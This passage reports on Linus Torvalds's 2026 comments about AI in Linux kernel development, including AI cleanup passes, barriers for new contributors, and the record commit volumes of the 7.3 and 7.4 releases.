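Torvalds had been more cautious a few days earlier at Open Source Summit Europe in Prague. "I actually really like using AI," he told Dirk Hohndel, but he added that people need to be "very careful" when using it for real and important work. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds On Why AI Works For Him* (2026) also quotes his story about the screen of a guitar pedal he was building. He first gave an LLM only a prompt, which produced a "horrendous" result, and then pointed it to the working but ugly version he had written in C. He said AI was helping developers find security holes and improve the kernel, but that maintainers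 were overwhelmed by questionable reports and "mindless band-aid kind of patches".

These remarks are compatible with his July message, in which he called AI useful but sometimes painful. He went further when he told the summit that it was time to make it harder for new people to contribute code, and to stop the kind of teaching that Kroah-Hartman and others had done for years.

He also described ending every session with a cleanup pass, in which the LLM spends a couple of hours on jobs such as checking that the comments match the code. A free LLM account doesn't allow that much work. LWN's reporter asked whether this might drive away bright new developers. Torvalds answered that the kernel community wanted only serious developers, and that being serious included having enough resources.

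In July, Torvalds had promised that nobody would have to use AI. No rule adopted in October broke that promise, but the promise would mean less if maintainers came to expect patches as polished as those from a two-hour cleanup pass. A student without a paid account could do the same checks by hand, but much more slowly.

There is a reasonable case for making it harder to contribute. Almost anyone can now generate a plausible patch in minutes, and a maintainer who explains its faults may be teaching someone who only pastes the explanation into an LLM. But Torvalds's plan could leave the kernel with fewer reviewers in a few years, because nobody starts out skilled, as Pinchart pointed out in May.

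### The volume of AI-assisted fixes

The pressure on maintainers continued to grow that autumn. Version 7.3-rc2, released on 6 September, was unusually large for a second release candidate. Torvalds wrote that this might be random, but that everyone would blame AI because it was "an easy thing to blame". Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, counted 615 commits from 292 contributors and argued that the Assisted-by lines could show whether he was right. Counting those lines would have given only a minimum for AI use, as earlier counts had.

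The merge window for version 7.4 then set a record of 19,671 commits, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). That is about 1,400 a day over two weeks. It is also more than the 18,533 changes in nearly all of the 7.3 cycle, but that count left out merges, so the figures aren't fully comparable.

Torvalds thought AI might not be the only cause. Rudra (2026) reported in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* that another possible reason was the expectation that 7.4 would become the next long-term support version. Companies like to get their code into such versions. That can explain part of the jump from 7.3 to 7.4, but not why 7.3 was already so large.

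On 8 November, Torvalds (2026) wrote in *Linux 7.4-rc2* that AI fixes were responsible for much of another big release candidate. He planned to stop mentioning this and "just take it for granted". The most widespread edits in that release came from Coccinelle, an older tool, which made simple one- and two-line changes to thousands of files.

Torvalds also passed on a report from Alexei Starovoitov that BPF developers were now fixing bugs faster than people reported new ones. Torvalds called this "lovely if true" and thought most other parts of the kernel hadn't reached that point. Starovoitov knew the work well, with 40 changes of his own in that release candidate, but he was also a longtime supporter of AI review.

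If he was right, the BPF developers were working through a backlog that AI had exposed, and the flood of reports there might be temporary. They had also been among the first to receive AI reviews of new patches. Those reviews may have helped by keeping new bugs out, but a few very productive developers could have had the same effect. Torvalds told readers not to expect relief soon, but maybe to hope for it.
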